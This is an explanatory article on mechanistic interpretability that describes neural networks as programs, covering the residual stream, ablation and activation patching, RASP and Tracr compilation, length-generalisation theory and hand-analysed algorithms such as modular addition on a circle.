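# Describing neural networks as programs: variables, operations and functions, and where the description fails

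## Describing a neural network as a program

A neural network is a long calculation. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds the results and applies a few simple non-linear steps to produce output numbers. The multipliers are the weights, which training sets. The intermediate results are the activations, which the network computes afresh for every input. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, developers can train a network that works without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this by studying the weights and activations. Researchers in the field often describe their findings in programming terms. They say that some part of the activations holds a variable, that a component carries out an operation on it, or that several components together act as a function.

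A description of this kind is a program-like abstraction if it is shorter than the weights it represents. Finding out whether it is also true of the network requires empirical evidence and some knowledge of the network's components.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are almost all transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through a series of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. Every component reads from the stream through a matrix of weights, computes something, and adds its result back in. If h is the stream when it enters a layer, the layer computes

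h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and later layers receive information from earlier ones only through it.

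Attention heads move information between positions using two separate sets of weights. One set determines how much attention each position gets. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position the head can attend to, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets. The other set determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, and in what form it adds this to the stream. This separation causes errors that one can test for. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The attention depends on "keep" together with "in" or "at", and the copied content depends on "keep" together with "mind" or "bay", but no step depends on all three words. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues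 found such errors frequently in small trained models.

An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The non-linear function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that, roughly, attention routes information while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts.

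### Olah's comparison

The likeness to reverse engineering software is older than most work on transformers. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, a study of image networks, compared weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers that still need variable names. A year later Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the comparison out in full. Its main rows are these:

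| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable (a memory location) | Neuron or feature direction |

A compiled binary is the machine code that a computer runs. It determines everything the program does but lacks the names and comments that made the source code readable. A network's weights are likewise complete but unreadable. The architecture corresponds to the processor because it fixes which steps are available and in what order. RASP, a small programming language, makes this comparison literal by using instructions that correspond to the parts of a transformer. Activations are the working memory of one run. The comparison between features and variables matters most to Olah. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations.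 Olah compares finding features to working out which part of memory holds which variable.

Comparing a trained network to a compiled program makes the network seem easier to understand than it is. Someone who reverse-engineers a binary usually knows that a person once wrote readable source code for it, but no such code ever existed for a trained network.

Olah's argument for taking the comparison seriously starts from the size of the input space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can understand a language model by going through its inputs. Researchers can instead study toy networks with few inputs, or a network's behaviour near a single input. Olah argues that realistic inputs, which he once thought were the only ones that mattered, still vary in far too many ways, because an arbitrary object could enter the frame of any photograph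 from any side.

Software engineers can reason about programs with input spaces just as large, because code is a finite description whose length does not grow with the number of inputs it handles. A network's weights are also a finite description, but each weight only relates one activation to another. Reading the weights therefore requires understanding the activations first, just as reading y = x + 5 requires knowing what x and y stand for. The activations also form a high-dimensional space. Programmers make a program's memory understandable by dividing it into variables that they can think about one at a time, and Olah concludes that interpretability researchers must find a similar division of activations. He considers this more important than modularity, because a program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory has no coherent variables would be much harder.

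The argument is sound, but it shows only what a network must be like for anyone to read it as code, not whether trained networks are like that. The obvious units for such a reading are not promising. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations spread over more than one layer.

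### A network small enough to read

The function max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, needs only one hidden neuron, because

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The neuron receives *a* with weight −1 and *b* with weight +1 and applies ReLU. A separate connection carries *a* unchanged to the output, much as the residual stream carries a vector past an MLP, and the network adds it to the neuron's value. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the neuron's value is ReLU(2) = 2 and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the neuron's value is ReLU(−2) = 0 and the output is 5 + 0 = 5.

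A variable is a part of the activations that holds one meaningful quantity and can be changed separately from the rest. In this network, the hidden neuron is a variable that holds b − a when b is larger than a, and zero otherwise. An operation is a step that a component carries out on variables, in this case subtracting a from b and replacing a negative result with zero. A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a network can apply in many contexts. The whole network is a function, since feeding its output and a third number c into a second copy gives max(a, b, c). A circuit is the subset of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Here the circuit is the whole network, but in a language model it should be a small part.

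Now store the same two inputs in a mixed form. Let one input neuron hold u = 0.6a + 0.8b and the other v = −0.8a + 0.6b. This is a rotation, so it loses nothing: a = 0.6u − 0.8v, and b − a = 0.2u + 1.4v. A network with its weights adjusted to match computes

0.6u − 0.8v + ReLU(0.2u + 1.4v).

For a = 3 and b = 5, u is 5.8 and v is 0.6, and the output is again 3 + 2 = 5. The two networks give the same output for every input, but in the second, neither input neuron corresponds to a or to b. Raising u by 1 raises a by 0.6 and b by 0.8. Raising a alone by 1 requires raising u by 0.6 and lowering v by 0.8. The variable a still exists as a direction across two neurons, but a researcher who inspected neurons one at a time would miss it.

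Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special significance.

Individual coordinates do matter inside an MLP, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If the small network has a second hidden neuron that computes a − b, the values before ReLU are 2 and −2, and ReLU turns them into 2 and 0. If the rotation is applied first, the values become −0.4 and −2.8. ReLU turns both into zero, and no later weight can recover the 2. Olah calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. He expects features to line up with neurons more often there, just as programs tend to keep related information in one byte when the processor works on bytes. In large models, features often don't line up with neurons, partly because of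 superposition, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions.

The mixture u also shows why "feature" is hard to define. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, including u. Olah objects that this treats a "car detector" and an arbitrary "car and cat detector" alike, and he prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Sharkey and colleagues think the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Here, a feature counts as a variable only if one can change it without changing the rest.

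### Ablation and patching

Observing a network's activations reveals correlations, which easily mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but does not yet combine them. A classifier trained on that layer's activations will find a "dog head detector" because those features together predict a dog head. Researchers intervene on the network to find out what it uses.

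Ablation removes a component or fixes its value. Setting the hidden neuron of the max network to zero lowers the output for (3, 5) from 5 to 3 but leaves the output for (5, 3) at 5. The effect depends on both the inputs and the replacement value. In this network, zero means that b is not the larger number, so it is not a neutral replacement. In bigger networks, zero ablation typically produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average value, or use its values on other inputs drawn at random and average the effects of many such swaps. The choice of metric also matters, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes, and papers often leave these choices implicit.

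Patching is more selective. It copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher

1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of one MLP with the saved values;
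3. records how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every other MLP.

If patching a component changes the answer, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt would instead locate components that carry information about the language of the text. Patching cannot reveal components that handle what the two prompts share. For example, patching between sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders will not reveal a component that makes the answer a country, because both answers are countries.

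Copying activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone then has no effect, but damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough and damaging A alone has no effect. Language models contain components arranged in this second way. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads make up for part of the lost effect, about 70 per cent in one case according to Heimersheim and Nanda. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching any one of several components can be enough to flip a decision, even though removing any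 single one does not. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour.

Most patching experiments change one component at a time, and circuit descriptions then assume that the measured effects hold whatever the other components do. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines that assumption. If A feeds into B, patching A makes B recompute from the new value, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither patch produces a state in which A has changed and B has been set independently, so the experiments miss any interaction that appears only in such states. If the connections are linear and the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches miss 30 per cent of the dimensions of the space of explanations with two components, and 71.4 per cent with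 five.

Kadu and colleagues then ran the missing experiment on two connected types of attention head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The heads are part of a circuit that identifies which of two named people receives something. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. This is reassuring about one well-studied connection, but they treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

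### Four tests for a description

A program-like description can fail in different ways, and four tests together catch most of them. The description should match the network's outputs, predict the effects of interventions, hold on inputs other than those used to find it, and be much shorter than the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, similarly requires evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

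Matching outputs is the easiest to check but supports the weakest conclusions. It shows what the network computes on the inputs tried, but almost nothing about how. For example, a rival description of the max network is "if b is larger, return b; otherwise return a", with the hidden neuron as a yes-or-no flag for "b is larger". This description gives the same output as the network on every pair of numbers.

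An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. When the network runs on a = 1 and b = 5, the neuron's value is 4, and we patch that value into a run on a = 3 and b = 5. If the neuron were a flag, it would be "yes" in both runs and the output would stay at 5. If it holds the excess of b over a, the output should be 3 + 4 = 7, which is what the network outputs. Passing this test supports a description's claim about where a variable is stored and how later steps use it. This is initial evidence that the description is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network itself computes. The evidence is not conclusive, because an intervention can produce the predicted output through the wrong mechanism, a problem that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies directly. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison, because any damage may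 hurt performance.

Testing a description on new inputs helps to show whether it merely summarises the sample. Someone who had only looked at pairs with a larger than b could describe the max network as "return a". On those pairs the outputs match, and ablating the hidden neuron changes nothing, as the description predicts. But the description fails when b is larger. Patching results likewise apply only to the prompts tested. A successful test is stronger evidence when the new inputs differ more from the original sample. Success on new examples of the same type shows that the description was not an accident of sampling. Longer sequences or larger numbers are harder to get right, and they help to tell a general method from a heuristic, a rule that works only on some inputs. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its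 behaviour even on arbitrary inputs.

A description must also be short, because a printout of all the weights would pass every other test. Elhage and colleagues came close to having such a description for their one-layer models, which contained attention heads and no MLPs. They could rewrite each head as tables that relate tokens directly to tokens, and could say what every entry meant. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries. They compare the result to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is far too much content for anyone to keep in mind. A description is short enough if a person can use it to work out what the network will do on an input nobody has run, which was the point of Olah's comparison to code.

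Whatever a shortened description omits may still affect the output. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Some of the omitted components may handle edge cases, where a short description is most likely to be wrong.

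## Programs that a transformer can run in principle

A description of a network as a program can be true only if the network's architecture can run that program. Researchers don't need to look inside a trained model to study which programs an architecture can run. They write programs in RASP or a similar language, then either prove what such programs can compute or set a network's weights by hand to run one.

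### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value for each token position. A program starts with two of them: *tokens*, which holds the input, and *indices*, which holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It builds new sequences with three kinds of instruction:

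| Instruction | Effect | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Compares a key at each position with a query at each position and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as being equal | A head's attention pattern |
| Aggregate | Gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it | The content a head moves |
| Element-wise operation | Computes a new value at each position from the values already there | An MLP |

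Select produces a grid of ones and zeros, the selector matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each key. A head reproduces a row by giving very low attention scores to the positions with zeros and equal, higher scores to those with ones. If a row contains a single one, aggregate copies the value at that position. RASP allows any element-wise operation, because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function of the numbers at one position.

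### Reversing "abcd"

The RASP program for reversing a string first works out the string's length, then finds the opposite position for each token, and finally copies. On "abcd" it runs as follows:

1. The head in the first layer attends equally to all positions and averages the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, which marks the start of the string. Every position receives 1/4.
2. The first MLP inverts 1/4 to get the length, 4, and computes length − index − 1. This gives 3, 2, 1, 0, the position that each place in the output should copy from.
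3. The head in the second layer uses 3, 2, 1, 0 as queries and the indices 0, 1, 2, 3 as keys, and selects the pairs that are equal.
4. The same head copies the token at each selected position, which gives "dcba".

The selector matrix in step 3 is:

| | Key 0 (a) | Key 1 (b) | Key 2 (c) | Key 3 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position 0, query 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Position 1, query 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
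| **Position 2, query 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Position 3, query 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program needs two layers with one head each for a string of any length. The two heads can't share a layer, because the second head's queries depend on the length that the first one helps to compute. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on this task to test the layer count. Two-layer models averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy, while one-layer models reached 23.1 per cent, or 41.2 per cent with twice as many heads.

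This version requires heads that can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Most language models can only attend backwards, so they would have to write the reversed string after the original.

### Compiling programs into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that produces them. Tracr turns a RASP program into a graph of operations and lists the values that each variable can take. It translates each element-wise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. It then assigns these components to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices.

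In a compiled model, each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the subspaces of all the other variables. This lets a component write to one variable without changing the others. A numerical variable needs one direction. A variable with a fixed list of possible values usually gets one direction per value, with a 1 in the direction for the current value and 0 in the rest. The model therefore has variables in the strict sense by construction, and their locations are known.

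One example from Lindner and colleagues computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", an MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into a direction named *is_x*. An attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into a second direction. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and the other 12 hold the input.

Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability tools. When a tool proposes an explanation of a trained network, there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. With a compiled model, researchers can check whether the tool finds the right variables in the right layers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used this approach to test a method that estimates whether two networks run the same program. The method compares how easily a linear transformation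 turns one network's activations into the other's. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. They built 100 variants of each program, and all 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy could not have revealed the differences between the programs. The method gave high scores to pairs of models built from the same program. Pairs built from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program scored only 0.01.

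Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that such a test is easy to pass, because compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. In trained networks, features often overlap in superposition. To imitate this, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that squeezed a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left its other weights unchanged. The "x"-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate direction for each possible position. So even mild training can change how a network stores a variable, and the original program is then no longer an exact description to test against.

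Like RASP, the language Cajal compiles to a network. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Cajal as a small language for programs that work with true and false values, and proves that its compiler is correct.

### What fixed depth rules out

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A program with ten aggregations, each dependent on the one before, therefore needs at least ten layers. But a transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten tokens long or ten thousand. For this reason, RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, and no open-ended recursion, in which a function calls itself until it reaches a stopping point.

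*On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (Huybrechs, 2025) illustrates how depth can grow with the size of a problem. Huybrechs built networks that sort their inputs exactly, using ReLU layers but no attention. They combine many small units that compute the larger and smaller of two numbers, much like the max network described earlier. Sorting 16 numbers takes 10 rounds of comparisons, and sorting 16,384 takes 105. The larger network has 112 billion parameters, but all except 15.4 million are zero.

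A task that people solve with a loop may also have a parallel solution. For example, a transformer can sort a list of any length in two layers if the items are distinct. The first layer uses attention to count how many items are smaller than each one, which gives that item's position in the sorted list. In the second layer, an attention head moves each item to its position.

Complexity theory helps separate tasks that have such shortcuts from those that probably don't. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers cannot solve anything outside TC⁰ in a single pass. If standard conjectures are right, tracking five objects through a long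 series of rearrangements and evaluating a long logical formula are both outside TC⁰. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, is inside it.

One way past this limit is to repeat layers. Weiss and colleagues mention a transformer design with a control unit that can repeat the same layers as many times as needed. Lindner and colleagues mention a theoretical construction that is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory.

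The other way is to let the model write out intermediate text, or a chain of thought. A language model runs once for each token and takes its earlier output as input, so generating text is a loop. The text stores the state that the model would otherwise have to update internally. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used this to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. They labelled the digits of a string such as 00110 with letters, giving "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", and trained the model to write "+ c − d +", where plus means the count of 1s so far is even and minus means it is odd. At each step, the model only has to find the next 1 and flip the sign.

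### Which tasks should work on longer inputs

The parity model was part of a study of length generalisation, which means working correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. As noted earlier, this helps to tell a general method from a heuristic. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if

- a single transformer can represent the correct rule at every length;
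- the rule has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Its numbers are integers of limited size. Programs can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but cannot do arithmetic with positions. This excludes the reversal program above, which subtracts each index from the length.

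The conjecture matched the results on all seven tasks that Zhou and colleagues first tested. Models generalised well when they had to count from one number to another, find the most common symbol, sort, or copy a string in which no symbol repeats. They generalised poorly on addition, parity, and copying a string of only two symbols. A model can copy a string of unique symbols by finding the current symbol in the original and outputting the one after it. This lookup has several matches when symbols repeat, so the model also needs its exact position in the string.

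Zhou and colleagues could also change the outcome by changing the program a task requires. This is more convincing than sorting known successes from known failures, which could still be an explanation after the fact. With the written-out signs, every parity model trained on strings of up to 40 digits was perfect on strings of 50. For addition, they added position labels and had the model write the last digit of the answer first, so that each carry was available when needed. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit problems with the longest possible chains of carries. With the digits in the usual order, models failed on these problems until the training data included many more long carries. Intermediate text made performance worse when it was hard to produce with a short program, as in the task of finding the most common symbol.

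Another experiment tested whether transformers prefer short RASP-L programs in particular. The task was to say whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a model could have fitted the data while ignoring them. The shortest RASP-L program, however, searches for a zero in any position. The trained transformer did the same, with 100 per cent accuracy on inputs that had a zero among the last five bits.

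### What C-RASP adds

Zhou and colleagues never fully formalised RASP-L, so failing to find a short program for a task doesn't prove that there isn't one. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with an extended version of C-RASP, or counting RASP. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far have some property, adds, subtracts and compares the counts, and combines the true or false results of the comparisons. The extended version can also use limited information about position, such as what the previous symbol was.

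Checking whether brackets balance takes only a few lines:

- depth = number of "(" so far − number of ")" so far
- error = depth is below 0
- balanced = the number of errors so far is 0, and depth is 0

For "(()())" the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts. For "())(" it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The final depth is correct, but the depth falls below 0 at the third symbol, so the program rejects.

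Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learning procedure trained on inputs up to length n/2 will, once n is large enough, produce a transformer that is correct up to length n. The procedure is given the correct output for every training input and selects a transformer that fits them all and minimises a particular measure of complexity. Below any given level of complexity, the transformers it can choose from implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output at some length, so long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

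A formal definition also makes it possible to prove that a task has no program. Huang and colleagues showed that in the transformers covered by their guarantee, the first half of an input can influence the second half only through a summary whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a summary can hold a count, since a count up to a million takes only about 20 bits, but it is too small for copying an arbitrary string of a million symbols. Addition fails for the same reason. Parity has no C-RASP program either, and neither does deciding whether the last symbol in a string, ignoring any "e", is a "b", because counting symbols does not reveal which one came last.

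Huang and colleagues compared these predictions with transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, 13 had C-RASP programs, and models generalised on those and failed on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also fitted the theory. The team chose training settings by how well models performed on inputs shorter than 100 symbols, so the experiments show that transformers can generalise with suitable settings, but not that every training run will succeed.

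The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute this length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether a program accepts at least one string, by testing it on all strings up to the computed length. This is impossible because C-RASP programs can encode polynomial equations, and no algorithm can decide in general whether these have whole-number solutions. Yang and colleagues did find a bound for transformers that compute everything at a fixed numerical precision, as real hardware does. The bound grows exponentially with program size, and some programs require examples that long.

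*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also accounts for the number of training examples in fixed-precision models. Its guarantee requires training strings to reach a threshold length. At exactly that length, very few random strings distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one. With two symbols and a threshold of 20, the guarantee needs about a million times as many examples at this length as it does with much longer strings. In the paper's experiments too, training on a few long strings could be better than training on many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

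C-RASP also limits what a transformer can gain from writing intermediate text. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program generates the text from a fixed vocabulary, the combined system still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. Intermediate text makes a transformer Turing-complete in principle, but the theory does not predict that it can learn to use this power on longer problems. The obstacles are copying and finding the latest value of a variable. Kraus and colleagues get around them by giving each memory location its own label and recording only changes. If a bit starts at 0, for example, it is now 1 exactly when the text records more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, so the program can find its value by counting. This method requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem.

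### Whether training finds the program

None of these results shows that a trained transformer contains the program someone wrote for its task. Huybrechs calls the question of whether training can find such weights "largely separate" from what networks can represent. The learner in Huang and colleagues' proof is given every short input and searches for a simple solution that fits perfectly, while real training uses a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights step by step. Zhou and colleagues present their conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the learned weights resemble a compiled program.

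The attention patterns in Weiss and colleagues' trained models are mixed evidence that transformers learn the RASP programs. In the model that reversed strings, the second layer's head matched the selector matrix above. The first layer's head attended most to the last position, whereas the program's length calculation requires equal attention to all positions. The model appears to have found the length another way. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, yet one-layer models reached 99 per cent accuracy. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurred and worked out the sorted list from the totals, which was practical because the alphabet was small. Weiss and colleagues got transformers to reproduce the intended attention patterns for sorting and two other tasks, but they did this by rewarding the match during training.

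*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between the programs transformers can run and the programs trained transformers do run. To investigate it, the paper translates trained weights into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. A model's success on longer inputs is a reason to look for a short program inside it, but does not show which program the model runs.

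## Algorithms found by hand in small trained networks

The most direct way to find out which program a trained network runs is to train a small one on a single task and analyze how it computes its outputs. The network is small enough to examine weight by weight, and researchers choose a task with known solutions so that they have candidate algorithms to look for.

### Automata from recurrent networks

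Researchers were doing this long before transformers existed. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a set of state neurons after each symbol. A finite automaton also updates a state after each symbol, but it has a fixed list of possible states and a table that gives the next one. In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to an automaton that a computer had generated at random. To recover it from a trained network, they

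1. divided each state neuron's range into a few equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state;
2. recorded which state followed which after each symbol;
3. merged the redundant states with a standard algorithm.

Different numbers of intervals gave different automata. Giles and colleagues picked a small one, with ten states, that kept reappearing across settings and networks. It was exactly the automaton that had generated the strings. The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent, but the extracted automaton classified strings of any length correctly.

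The extracted automaton captured the rules behind the data, but it was a slightly inaccurate description of the network, which made mistakes that the automaton did not. Small errors in the state neurons can build up over a long string, and an automaton has no equivalent of these errors. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, went on to study the quality of extracted rules, including how to choose when one network yields several automata. Barez and colleagues see this early work as a forerunner of the search for circuits in language models.

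### Addition on a circle

The best-known algorithm recovered from a transformer performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 10 plus 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

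Let p be the modulus and k a whole number, called a frequency, that sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. With w = 2πk/p, the number a has the angle wa. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
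   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies and picks the c with the highest total.

A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so step 3 gives its highest value when c equals a + b modulo p.

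Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The correct answer is 2, because 9 − 7 = 2. For k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97, which is the position of the number 2 on the circle. Steps 3 and 4 then give these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
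| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer is only 0.38 ahead of its neighbours, but with all three it is 3.5 ahead of every other answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

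The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The formula in step 3, with one fitted weight per frequency, explains 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Ten directions in the MLP activations matter, a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except those ten directions, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they removed the ten directions instead, the network did worse than rating all answers equally likely would. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

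Deleting most of the activations improved the network's performance. As with the automata, the description does slightly better on the task than the original network, so the network must also be doing something that the description leaves out.

Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain why the network soon got all its training pairs right but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data, when it improved abruptly. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's performance with only its five key frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs, then gradually built the circle-based algorithm until about epoch 9,400, with almost no visible effect on its test results. Those results jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed what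 the network had memorised. The change shows up in these measurements before it shows up in test results, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the content it moves by an attention weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value so that it could not do this multiplication. They concluded that the models with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they named the Clock, and that the models with constant attention used a different one, the Pizza.

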